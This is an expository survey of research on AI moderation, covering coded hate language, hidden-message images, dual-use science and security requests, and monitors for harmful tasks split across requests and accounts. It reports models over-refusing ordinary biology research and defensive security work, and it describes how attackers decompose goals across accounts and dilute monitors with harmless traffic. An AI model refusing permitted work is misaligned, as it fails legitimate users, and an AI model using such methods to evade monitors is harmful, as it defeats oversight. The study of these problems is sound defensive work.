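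Seven open-weight models were then tested on identifying the same words. The best, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 80.0 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. The difference between the forums is misleading because the experts had marked 1,401 of the candidates from Incels but only 399 from Stormfront. Marking every candidate would score 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront, so Llama improved on that baseline by about 17 points for Incels and 41 for Stormfront.

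Llama also had to define the coded words. Given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. With the full instructions and ten posts that used the word, it defined 90.3% correctly. With ten posts, it defined 73.5% of the Stormfront terms correctly, perhaps because many of them are acronyms or symbols that a reader can't work out from the surrounding text. The sample posts can also lack the coded meaning. "Apache" is a coded reference to a transphobic joke, but all its sample posts were about actual helicopters.

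These results suggest that the model mostly lacked context. A moderation system that sees one message at a time would lack it too, even with a larger model. Another possible cause, according to de Kock and colleagues, is that developers often remove toxic text from training data so that their models won't write it, which may also leave the models less able to recognize it. When the researchers trained a small language model on millions of posts from the two forums, it became better at judging how radical other texts were.

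Forum members also use in-group words to discuss diet and exercise, so a system that flags these words will flag much harmless conversation.

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, tested newer models on coded language that is not hateful at all. Some Chinese-speaking customers hide complaints in online reviews that look positive or neutral. The Chinese for "not tasty", spoken quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat", so a reviewer can write "newspaper eat" and other Chinese speakers will understand. The researchers labeled 7,744 reviews from Google Maps and found coded language in 900. The models received a definition and examples before judging the reviews:

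| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 80% |

The three larger models found most of the coded reviews, but about a quarter to a third of their flags were wrong. The proportion of wrong flags would be much higher in ordinary use, because coded reviews are rare. The researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews without searching for coded phrases and found 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek's scores come from the full collection, its false-positive rate was about 3%. At that rate, about 8% of its flags on typical restaurant reviews would be correct.

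### Hidden images

An image can hide a message in the arrangement of an ordinary scene. For example, people and buildings in a street may form letters that are easier to see from a distance. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) created 1,860 such images from 62 slurs and hate symbols. Three annotators found the message in 1,571 of them. They noticed it at once in 1,031 images, and in the other 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture.

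Of six moderation classifiers tested on these images, the best caught 21% of those with hidden slurs and 25% of those with hidden symbols. Of nine general models that can read pictures, the best caught 10% and 9%. GPT-4o recognized every slur and symbol as hateful when it appeared openly, but only 2% to 3% when it was part of a scene. The models did little better when the hidden message was a single digit. They had failed to detect the message at all, so better knowledge of hate symbols would not have helped.

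Blurring the images and increasing their contrast helps the models as well as people. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 3% to 70%, and the best classifier's rose from 21% to 82%. That test included only hateful images, so it does not show whether these changes also make the systems flag harmless ones. A separate classifier trained on both hateful and harmless hidden messages identified 94% correctly.

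By 2025, models could read much of the coded text that had a discoverable meaning, though they also raised many false alarms. They still missed most hidden images unless someone processed the pictures first. The newest models in these studies date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

### What people agree on

A recognizer's score is only as reliable as the labels behind it. The five collections differ greatly in how often their annotators agreed:

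| Collection | What people judged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | Is the statement toxic? | 0.46 |
| Wen and colleagues | Is the reply toxic? | "moderate to substantial" |
| de Kock and colleagues | Is the word in-group language? | 0.76 and 0.79 |
| Qu and colleagues | Can you see the hidden message? | 0.78 |
| Wan and colleagues | Does the review contain coded language? | 0.99 |

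Kappa depends on how common each label is, so small differences between collections mean little. The figures for in-group words also come from a trial with only 50 words per forum, after which a single expert labeled each forum's list. But agreement was clearly higher when people judged whether a hidden meaning was present than when they judged whether a text was toxic. People can point to a hidden message once they have found it, but they may understand a remark the same way and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

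A recognizer that misses a coded review is almost certainly wrong, but one that disagrees with a ToxiGen label may still agree with one of the three raters. Near-perfect agreement with labels like ToxiGen's would show that a recognizer had learned the raters' majority opinion. Experts on technical subjects also disagree about harm, for different reasons.

### Judging the request or the answer

Unlike the recognizers discussed so far, a prompt filter may have to judge a request when the harm appears only later, in the answer. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, tested how well a label on the request predicts a harmful answer. They sent 6,000 requests to seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and obtained 41,944 usable exchanges. Each request was already labeled benign or malicious in its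 source dataset. The researchers then labeled each answer by whether it complied with a malicious intent.

An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did most of this labeling. Two people checked 1,050 exchanges, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.66. One considered 161 of the answers harmful, and the other 103. Gemini's kappas with them were 0.83 and 0.67, so it agreed with each person at least as well as they agreed with each other.

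The request labels and answer labels agreed on 50.46% of the exchanges, and kappa was only 0.06. The published totals imply roughly this division:

| | Answer harmful | Answer safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Request labeled malicious** | 1,490 | 20,730 |
| **Request labeled benign** | 50 | 19,680 |

About 53% of the requests were labeled malicious, and 3.7% of the answers were labeled harmful. Two unrelated sets of labels with those proportions would agree on about 47% of exchanges, so the observed 50% agreement is barely better than chance.

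Nearly all the disagreement behind the low kappa, however, comes from requests that were labeled malicious but received a safe answer, which would be false alarms if the labels were used as a filter. About 97% of the harmful answers followed requests labeled malicious, so blocking every request with that label would have stopped almost all the harm, but it would also have turned away more than half of all requests.

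The gap looks larger because the paper counts *prompt injections*, texts that try to override a model's instructions, as malicious. By the paper's counts, 2,658 of the 3,178 malicious requests, or 84%, came from collections of these injections. An injection might tell a translation program to write a poem instead of translating. A model that obeys has been manipulated, but the poem is harmless. The other 520 requests asked directly for something harmful. A fairer comparison would use only these requests and benign ones.

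The study gives better evidence that the outcome depends on which model answers. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the requests, but all seven did so for only 18 of these, or 3.5%. Exactly one model gave a harmful answer to 159 requests. Models from the same developer tended to fail on the same requests. For example, all three of Google's Gemma models failed on 43 requests where no other model did. A request's label can't predict these differences because it is the same for every model.

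Showing a classifier the answer as well helped considerably. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete exchanges, then tested them with and without the answer. Four of the five had similar results:

| Input to the four classifiers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 59–67% | 46–49% |
| Request and answer | 72–76% | 58–64% |

Recall and precision both rose, so flagging more exchanges does not by itself explain the improvement. The fifth classifier, a version of Llama Guard, did best with the answer, at 88% recall and 75% precision. Without the answer, its precision was 7%. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much the answer helps, because all five classifiers had been trained on exchanges that included one. A classifier trained only on requests might do better with requests alone.

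When the five classifiers were given only the first 30% of an answer, they reached about 85% to 95% of their score on the whole answer, using a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds. A system could therefore stop many harmful answers early, although an answer that began harmlessly might run longer before a classifier detected the harm.

### Requests that never name the harm

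Video generation provides stronger evidence of harm that a prompt filter can't detect. In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a model that shows viewers each part of a video as soon as it is ready. A language model used as a prompt filter blocked 97.9% of the unsafe requests in their main benchmark, which named the harmful content directly. The researchers also wrote 509 requests that never named any harm (the previous study's identical number is a coincidence), and the filter blocked 21.8% of them.

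The 509 requests were of four kinds. *Implicit* requests described a situation that would be unsafe to show, without naming the unsafe thing. *Compositional* requests combined harmless details into something unpleasant, such as a butcher's shop in summer whose power has been off for three days. *Drifting* requests began with an ordinary scene and announced a change without saying what the change would be. The rest were plainly benign requests on risky subjects, such as a slaughterhouse filmed for a report on the food industry. A combination of automatic detectors judged the videos, and everyday requests served as a control:

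| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked by the filter | Harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Compositional | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Drifting | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Plainly benign, risky subject | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |
| Everyday control | 225 | 0% | 2.7% |

Cao and colleagues describe all 509 requests as unsafe in intention, but 130 of them are plainly benign. The filter blocked about 22% of the rest, almost the same as the 20.8% it blocked of the benign requests on risky subjects. It seems to have responded to the subject or form of a request more than to its purpose. For example, it blocked 64% of the implicit requests that began with an ordinary scene and 24% of those that did not.

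These separate percentages give only a minimum for how many harmful videos came from requests that the filter passed. Among the compositional requests, the filter blocked 11 and 22 led to harmful videos, so at least 11 harmful videos came from requests that it passed. The same reasoning gives at least 4 for the benign requests on risky subjects. The true numbers are probably much higher, since these minimums assume that every request the filter blocked was one that led to a harmful video.

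The benign requests are the most informative, because nothing in them asks for harm. Better analysis of a request could identify its subject as risky, but could not predict which of two identical requests for a boxing match would produce a gory video. The result of 23.8% depends heavily on what counts as harm. The detectors covered pornography, gore and disturbing images, among other things. Someone who asks for a film of a slaughterhouse or a life drawing class may expect blood or nudity, and may not consider the result harmful.

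Fifty people checked the detectors on 790 short pieces of video. They agreed well on whether to withhold a piece, with a kappa of 0.86. When borderline pieces counted as harmful, the detectors found 82.8% of the harm and 96.1% of their flags were right, but the share of correct flags fell to 81.4% when those pieces counted as safe. Slaughterhouse and life drawing footage is likely to include many borderline cases, so the rate of real harm from benign requests could be well below 23.8%, though it is unlikely to be as low as the 2.7% for everyday requests.

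A request can also describe only the start of a video. In a further 360 videos, the researchers replaced the request after the video had begun. The detectors found harm in 33.8% of the videos that switched to an unsafe request, and a filter that checked only the opening request could not have blocked them.

Checking the video reduced the number of harmful frames viewers would see, even when the request didn't seem harmful. Without a safeguard, the 509 videos would have shown viewers an average of 7.91 harmful frames each. A classifier that examined two frames per second reduced this to 2.08. The researchers' own system uses the generator's internal activity to determine when to run a video model that needs more compute. It reduced the average to 3.26 while checking fewer frames with that model.

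Some harm can't be seen in any single frame. A hand reaching toward a stove, for example, may look harmless until the next frames are shown. On the main benchmark, a classifier that processed each frame separately left 9.36 of 46.25 harmful frames per video, while a model that processed each part as a moving sequence left 0.91. The second model had an advantage because its outputs also helped determine which frames counted as harmful. But when people instead of detectors judged the frames in 70 complete videos, it still reduced the harmful frames from 48.6 to 1.2.

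## Dual-use technical questions and the limits of expert labels

A pharmacology student and a poisoner may both ask which medicines are dangerous to combine, just as a network defender and an intruder may both ask how malware survives a restart. A small classifier can interpret these questions as well as a large model can, because nothing in them is coded or implied. Whether an answer leads to harm depends on the asker's purpose, which the words may not reveal.

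Biologists faced this problem long before chatbots. In 2004 the US National Research Council introduced the term "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results someone could misuse. A US advisory board later defined *dual-use research of concern* as work that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge others could directly misapply, with serious consequences. Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, concluded that the label had not clearly identified which research needs extra scrutiny. One reason, according to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, is that misuse is hard to foresee "without extraordinary insight into the minds and plans of nefarious actors".

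### What a text reveals about its sender

The odds of a bad purpose are the number of ill-intentioned askers for each well-intentioned one. Bayes' rule gives the effect of reading a text on those odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (how often ill-intentioned askers send the text ÷ how often well-intentioned askers send it)

Suppose that 1 asker in 10,000 has a bad purpose, so the odds before reading a request are 1 to 9,999. If members of both groups send the same text equally often, the odds after reading it are still 1 to 9,999. A more capable reader can estimate more accurately how often each group sends the text, but can't use it to tell the groups apart if those rates are equal.

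Suppose that ill-intentioned askers send a text 50 times as often as well-intentioned ones. The odds that its sender is ill-intentioned rise to 50 to 9,999, or about 1 to 200. Although the text is strong evidence of a bad purpose, an operator that blocks it still turns away about 200 well-intentioned people for each ill-intentioned one.

The same reasoning limits the recall of any classifier that tries to detect bad purposes from text. If no text is more than 50 times as common among ill-intentioned askers as among everyone else, then neither is the set of texts that the classifier flags. Its recall therefore can't exceed 50 times its false-positive rate. At the 0.1% false-positive rate of the earlier base-rate example, it would catch at most 5% of ill-intentioned askers. To catch 90%, it would have to flag at least 1.8% of everyone else. Attackers who copy the wording of ordinary questions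 tighten this limit, but information from outside the text, such as a verified identity, can loosen it.

When there are 200 well-intentioned askers for every ill-intentioned one, refusing is worthwhile if stopping one ill-intentioned asker prevents more than 200 times the harm that refusing one well-intentioned asker causes. That could easily be true of instructions for making a pandemic virus, but probably not of an explanation that an attacker could find in a textbook. An operator can therefore decide sensibly without knowing who is asking, as long as it can judge how dangerous the answer would be. Companies depend on experts for that judgment.

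### How far judges agree

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 high-risk science questions. Each answer took about an hour and a half to rate. The raters scored how easily someone could carry out the answer, how much it added to public information, and how harmful it was overall.

In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) asked a simpler question about computer security prompts, which was whether each one requests working code or only an explanation. Five language models, rather than people, labeled the 3,133 prompts, which came from existing safety tests.

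In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether a detailed written policy produces agreement about harder questions. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values and gave them to twelve models from four companies. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. Three judge models then checked answers by OpenAI's models against OpenAI's published behavior rules.

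The agreement figures below are versions of kappa or a close relative of it:

| Study | Judges | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three doctoral candidates | How harmful is the answer overall? | 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | Three doctoral candidates | How easily could somebody carry it out? | 0.81 |
| Li and colleagues | Three doctoral candidates | How much does it add to public knowledge? | 0.77 |
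| Young and Moody | Five language models | Does the prompt request code or an explanation? | 0.88 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three language models | Does the answer follow OpenAI's rules? | 0.42 |

The doctoral candidates agreed better about the parts than about the whole. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because some answers are easy to carry out but not very harmful, while others concern an extreme weapon but leave out the practical details. Raters who agree on both facts may still weigh them differently. The researchers' own score avoids the problem with a formula:

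score = severity of the question × (ease of carrying out + added knowledge) ÷ 8

A refusal scores zero. Severity is rated from 1 to 5 and the other two parts from 1 to 4, so an answer rated 4 and 1 on those two parts scores the same as one rated 1 and 4. When the experts' ratings of the parts are combined, their agreement is 0.83. This shows that their ratings are consistent, but the formula, rather than the experts, sets how much each rating counts.

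Young and Moody report high agreement about the form of a request. This does not imply agreement about its danger, because a security tester may need code, and an explanation may be all a skilled attacker needs.

The 0.42 in the stress test means that any two judges agreed about 70% of the time, when chance would give about 48%. Every judge had the same detailed rules, but much of the disagreement came from reading the same rule differently. Conflicts within the rules were also a problem. On requests where OpenAI's five models differed most, the judges found by majority vote that all five had fallen short of the rules 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where the models differed least. The requests covered all kinds of subjects. The researchers designed them to be difficult, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary requests.

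Some datasets exclude questions that experts disagree about. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 biologists and biosecurity specialists write 542 questions in three tiers. Models should answer the most dangerous questions only for a few vetted safety researchers, the middle tier only for verified scientists, and the rest for anyone. Each question needed unanimous approval from its reviewers, which makes the labels more dependable but provides little evidence of how often experts would disagree about questions that users actually ask. The middle tier also has no single correct verdict, because the right response depends on who is asking.

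### Labels with more than two levels

Labels can also record disagreement. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) labeled requests about images, and the answers to them, on five levels from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. They ran three guard models on each item and gave it one of the two extreme labels only if all three agreed. Different patterns of disagreement determined the three middle levels.

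Three people then compared pairs of items and chose the riskier one. When the items were one level apart, people agreed with the labels' order 61.8% of the time, saw no difference 22.4% of the time and reversed it 15.8% of the time. When the items were two or more levels apart, the reversals fell to 5.8%. The levels therefore capture real differences in risk, though neighboring levels are hard to tell apart.

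An operator could use the middle levels to decide which exchanges need a more careful check. But a middle label does not always mean moderate danger. For example, one of the three guards processes only text, so its label may differ from the others because it doesn't receive the image. A third guard also can't establish the asker's purpose if the exchange contains no evidence of it.

### Refusals of scientists and security workers

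Operators that can't tell which users are dangerous often block whole subjects, and much of the burden falls on professionals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 61 ordinary research tasks adapted from published work, such as designing molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom researchers do. They also wrote 46 fictional tasks in which attached data concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software they tested refused 7% to 74% of the ordinary tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused more of the ordinary tasks than of the hazardous ones.

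The researchers made that result more likely by keeping obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks, though the ordinary tasks often contained them. They also say that a company could reasonably refuse some of the ordinary tasks. But systems that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more ordinary ones, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that most refusals were reactions to the subject. Most refusals came from filters that companies run outside the model. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the ordinary tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

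These concealed hazards differ from a pure dual-use question because the evidence is in the data, so a more capable recognizer could find it. Wintermute and colleagues tested this by asking the agents to judge each task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok then correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. In one setup, however, GPT-5.5's refusals of ordinary tasks also rose, to 20%, so it had become more cautious without clearly getting better at telling hazardous tasks from ordinary ones.

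The results from BioTIER are more encouraging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions that models should not answer for the general public, but it also refused 23.7% of those they should answer for anyone, mostly on subjects close to the dangerous ones. Most of the 52 models answered over 98% of the permitted questions, though many also answered most of the dangerous ones. Within weeks, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while the share of permitted questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. Bayes' rule does not prevent this kind of improvement, because BioTIER sorts questions by what they ask for, which a reader can see, and not by the asker's purpose.

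A high refusal rate is a poor measure of recognition. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares models on biology questions using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

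Language models also refuse requests from people doing defensive security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students sent to language models while defending live computer systems in a US competition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%, counting vague answers as refusals. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others. The models date from 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

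The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorized defenders, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues removed the statement of authorization from the same requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. They also report a 50% refusal rate for requests that had both a statement of authorization and offensive vocabulary, but their other percentages imply there were only about ten of these.

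They regard the higher refusal rate as a failure to take authorization into account. But an attacker can claim authorization as easily as a defender can, and by Bayes' rule, an unverifiable claim is evidence of a good purpose only if well-intentioned people make it more often than attackers do. Ignoring the claim may therefore be sensible. Treating it as a warning sign is justified only if attackers make it more often, which a study of defenders alone can't show.

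### Judging the answer instead of the asker

Since August 2025, OpenAI has trained models to consider what an answer would enable, rather than mainly what the user seems to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows why with two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks material. OpenAI's older model o3 fully answered the request that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the details even when the request sounded like an engineering exercise, and offered general guidance instead.

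During training, each answer receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general answer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as the safety rules allow. Under OpenAI's policy, it should still refuse if a user openly says they want to cause harm.

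In human reviews of requests related to illegal behavior, GPT-5's answers were safe 90% of the time, compared with 85% for o3. Reviewers found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many ways besides safety training, so a comparison of two smaller models that differed only in safety training is better evidence about the new training method. The smaller model trained with the new method scored 90% for safety, compared with 87% for the one trained with the old method. Reviewers found the first more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the second in 30%. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the new method made the smaller model more helpful but no safer, so the main gain there was fewer unnecessary refusals.

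This approach partly avoids the Bayes limit, because a model can give everyone the same limited answer when the purpose is unclear. But it relies on an unreliable line between general and dangerous information. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious wording. An AI grader judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. It judged 19% unsafe when models turned the request into a safer task and helped with that.

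High-level answers probably aren't more dangerous in themselves than direct ones. Models may have given high-level answers to the riskiest requests and answered milder ones directly. The grader's severity ratings were also further from the human average on dual-use answers than one person's typically were. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume an answer is safe just because it leaves out step-by-step instructions. Small changes in wording also affected whether models answered safely. Across five wordings of the same dual-use request, models were safe every time in 53% of cases, unsafe every time in 21% and inconsistent in 25%. GPT-5.4, which had OpenAI's newer safety training, often recognized that a request called for a limited answer but gave unsafe details anyway.

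Whoever judges an answer also needs to understand it. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), models wrote biological sequences, and the best AI judge detected only 17.5% of those that the study's tests classed as functionally hazardous. Recognizing hazardous sequences was harder than producing them because the judge's ability was limited, not because it lacked information about the asker, so better tools could help. In Li and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how much an answer added to public knowledge agreed only weakly with experts' ratings (0.40). Agreement rose to 0.72 when the model could search for each claim and follow a structured procedure.

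A recognizer can also consider the request and the answer together. In *Verifying Intent and Harm*, Thota, Lei and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent assess the request's intent, another assess the answer's harm and a third settle conflicts. The system wrongly blocked 6.2% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 11.6% for a single agent reasoning step by step. That is a useful improvement, but the first agent still has to infer the user's purpose mainly from the request's wording.

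Even if answers were judged perfectly, some professionals would not get the information they need. A vaccine researcher may need the same details that would help an attacker, and an answer that is safe for everyone must omit those details.

### Checking who is asking

Verified access adds information that the text of a request lacks. Anthropic's vetted program for life scientists is one example. Marshall and colleagues recommend such access for the middle tier of their questions, with oversight by the scientists' institutions.

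Suppose that vetting admits 80% of well-intentioned applicants and 2% of ill-intentioned ones. By Bayes' rule, approval divides the odds that a user is ill-intentioned by 40, so if 1 applicant in 10,000 is ill-intentioned, the odds among approved users are about 1 to 400,000. For a text that ill-intentioned users send 50 times as often as well-intentioned users do, the odds are about 1 to 8,000 with vetting and 1 to 200 without it. An operator could reasonably answer many more questions at the lower odds.

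But nobody knows the real admission rates, and the 2% in the example may be optimistic. Marshall and colleagues warn that users may share credentials or impersonate scientists, that some institutions supervise research better than others, and that proving someone's identity does not prove their intentions. A malicious employee of a respected laboratory could pass every check, so operators would still need to monitor approved accounts. Vetting also excludes legitimate people. In the example, one well-intentioned applicant in five gets no access. Students and independent security researchers may find it especially hard to qualify.

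### Removing knowledge from the model

A developer can also try to make the model unable to give the dangerous answer, for example by leaving the relevant material out of its training data, so that it matters less who is asking. This is likely to work best where harm depends on a narrow set of facts. Marshall and colleagues recommend it only for their most dangerous tier of biology, which they describe as a tiny part of the field. Hacking is harder to address this way because it draws on ordinary programming skills, which a developer can't remove without ruining the model for other work.

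Removing knowledge from a model also affects defenders and attackers alike. A company can unlock a filter for a verified security worker, but it can't restore missing knowledge without providing another model. Attackers may be able to get around the removal more easily if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone with enough computing power can then train it further. Orgad and colleagues found that further training restored much of the ability they had removed from their models by pruning. Teaching a model material that was never in its training data could take more effort, but much information about cyberattacks is public.

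A model that knows less may also be worse at recognizing harmful content, as de Kock and colleagues suspected was true of models trained without toxic text. A model that has never seen a type of attack may not notice when someone else's code carries it out. A developer that removes such material from its training data might therefore need a separate classifier trained on it.

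## Simulations of harmful tasks split across many requests

AI companies let their models answer most technical questions for anyone who asks. In a *split task*, a person takes advantage of this by dividing a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless, then combining the answers. Glukhov and colleagues called this mosaic prompting in the same work as their proof about encoded answers. Attackers have used it, including in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Outside researchers rarely have access to records of real attacks, so they create split tasks themselves and count how many a monitor catches.

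### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define the case formally. A user splits a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that meet two conditions:

- together, *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ achieve *h*;
- no single request *q*ᵢ achieves *h*.

On its own, the newest request gives almost no reason to suspect *h*, but together with all the earlier ones it may make *h* nearly certain.

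Bayes' rule shows how much stronger the evidence of a harmful goal can be when requests are considered together. Suppose that one user in a million has a harmful goal that requires answers on six ordinary subjects, and that 1 in 20 other users asks about each subject, independently of the other five. A request about one subject multiplies the odds that its sender has the goal by 20, to about 1 to 50,000. An operator would be unlikely to refuse a request at those odds. Requests about all six subjects from one sender multiply the odds by 20^6, or 64 million, to about 64 to 1.

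A recognizer that receives only one of the six requests can't improve on 1 to 50,000, however capable it is. A *stateful monitor* supplies the missing context by keeping evidence across conversations or accounts.

The calculation assumes that ordinary users' interests in the six subjects are unrelated, which is rarely true. If 1 ordinary user in 100,000 asks about all six, perhaps as a student of the field, the odds that someone who makes all six requests is malicious are only about 1 to 10. Linking the requests then makes the operator's dual-use problem much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

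### Questions that make splitting worthwhile

An attacker has a reason to split a task only if the available unrestricted models can't do it and the more capable models refuse. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built test questions with these properties. In their setup, a weak model without safeguards divides a question and combines the answers, while a strong model with safeguards answers the parts. They measure the strong model's contribution as

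uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

GPT-4.1 rewrote questions from an existing collection to make them more dangerous. The researchers kept a question only if several capable models agreed on its answer, Claude models refused it, and weak models usually got it wrong. About 1% of the biology candidates passed, leaving 50 questions. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The researchers judged correctness by agreement among models, so some answers may be wrong.

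GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When the weak model split the questions, the success rate rose to 50.6%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose from 3.0% to 46.0%. The questions were multiple choice, and the weak model alone did about as well as guessing.

Splitting also lowered accuracy on questions that the strong model did not refuse. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the parts, so it did not treat many of them as harmless.

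Brown and colleagues then tested whether the guard model Llama Guard 3 could distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of similar questions that models answer freely. Its AUROC was 0.60 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.71 for other kinds of attack. Training on examples raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The parts therefore contained some signs of harm, but fewer than other attacks.

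The researchers next gave the recognizer a memory of each simulated user's requests. From the 10 to 400 requests a user had sent, the system kept up to 30 that scored as most harmful and passed them to a classifier together. This raised the AUROC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the trained Llama Guard 8B only from 0.76 to 0.79. Context was necessary, but the larger model gained much more from it. When simulated attackers added many harmless requests, false positives rose considerably for every classifier. The study compares classifiers over a range of thresholds rather than at one fixed false-positive rate.

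### A task spread over many accounts

A memory for each user does not help if the attacker uses a new account for every part of the task. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) simulated this case with practice problems from computer security competitions. One model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and gave narrow assignments to copies of GPT-5.2 in separate conversations. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard problems. With the helpers, it solved about 37% when it disguised the purpose of the assignments and 40% when it did not.

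Another model, GLM-5, solved 90% of the problems without any helpers, so an attacker who had GLM-5 would gain little from splitting the work. The problems are therefore better for testing detection than for measuring how much danger splitting adds.

The standard monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, evaluated one conversation at a time. At a false-positive rate of 5% per session, it caught essentially every task that stayed within one conversation. It caught only about 20% of the tasks split across accounts, at false-positive rates that Brown and colleagues call modest.

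Their stateful monitor handles each new request in four steps:

1. The standard monitor gives the request, together with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster of conversations, which can come from any account. The new text joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Each cluster stores its most suspicious texts without duplicates.
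4. If the request's own score is high, or if its cluster has gathered enough suspicion from other sessions, a language model reads the request beside the most suspicious stored texts and decides whether to refuse it.

Suppose the standard monitor refuses requests that score 0.8 or more, and a cluster goes to review when its three highest scores total at least 1.5. Three requests from different accounts, scoring 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, would each pass the standard monitor, but their total of 1.6 would send the cluster to review.

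Clusters also keep the system fast. If 100,000 earlier conversations form 1,000 clusters, the system compares a new request with 1,000 clusters instead of 100,000 conversations. In the simulation, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the standard monitor. The rest waited for the language model's review.

### How much the shared memory helped

Brown and colleagues hid the split tasks among harmless transcripts of programming and web-browsing agents. A task counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests:

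| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | False-positive rate | Tasks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 2.72% | 75.0% |
| 10 | Stateful | 2.35–3.09% | 81.1–87.2% |
| 100 | Standard | 1.47% | 55% |
| 100 | Stateful | 1.47% | 65.8% |
| 100 | Standard | 9.01% | 85.0% |
| 100 | Stateful | 4.30% | 85.0% |

These figures can't be compared with the 20% above because they come from a different test. The last two rows show the clearest benefit. The standard monitor would have to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations to catch 85% of the tasks.

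The stateful monitor also caught tasks about 30% earlier, measured by the number of harmful steps an attacker took before detection. The researchers counted a missed task at its full length, so part of this apparent gain comes from missing fewer tasks. At the 4.30% setting, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of tasks, and attackers took at most 25.4 harmful steps in 99% of tasks. A standard monitor caught 68.3%, and attackers took at most 37.2 steps in 99% of tasks.

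Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly because the false-positive rates differ. The lead is 6 to 12 percentage points with 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, and about 11 points with 100. But the stateful monitor plainly did worse with more harmless traffic. Real traffic would be harder still, because if 100 conversations in a million are harmful, there are about 10,000 harmless ones for each.

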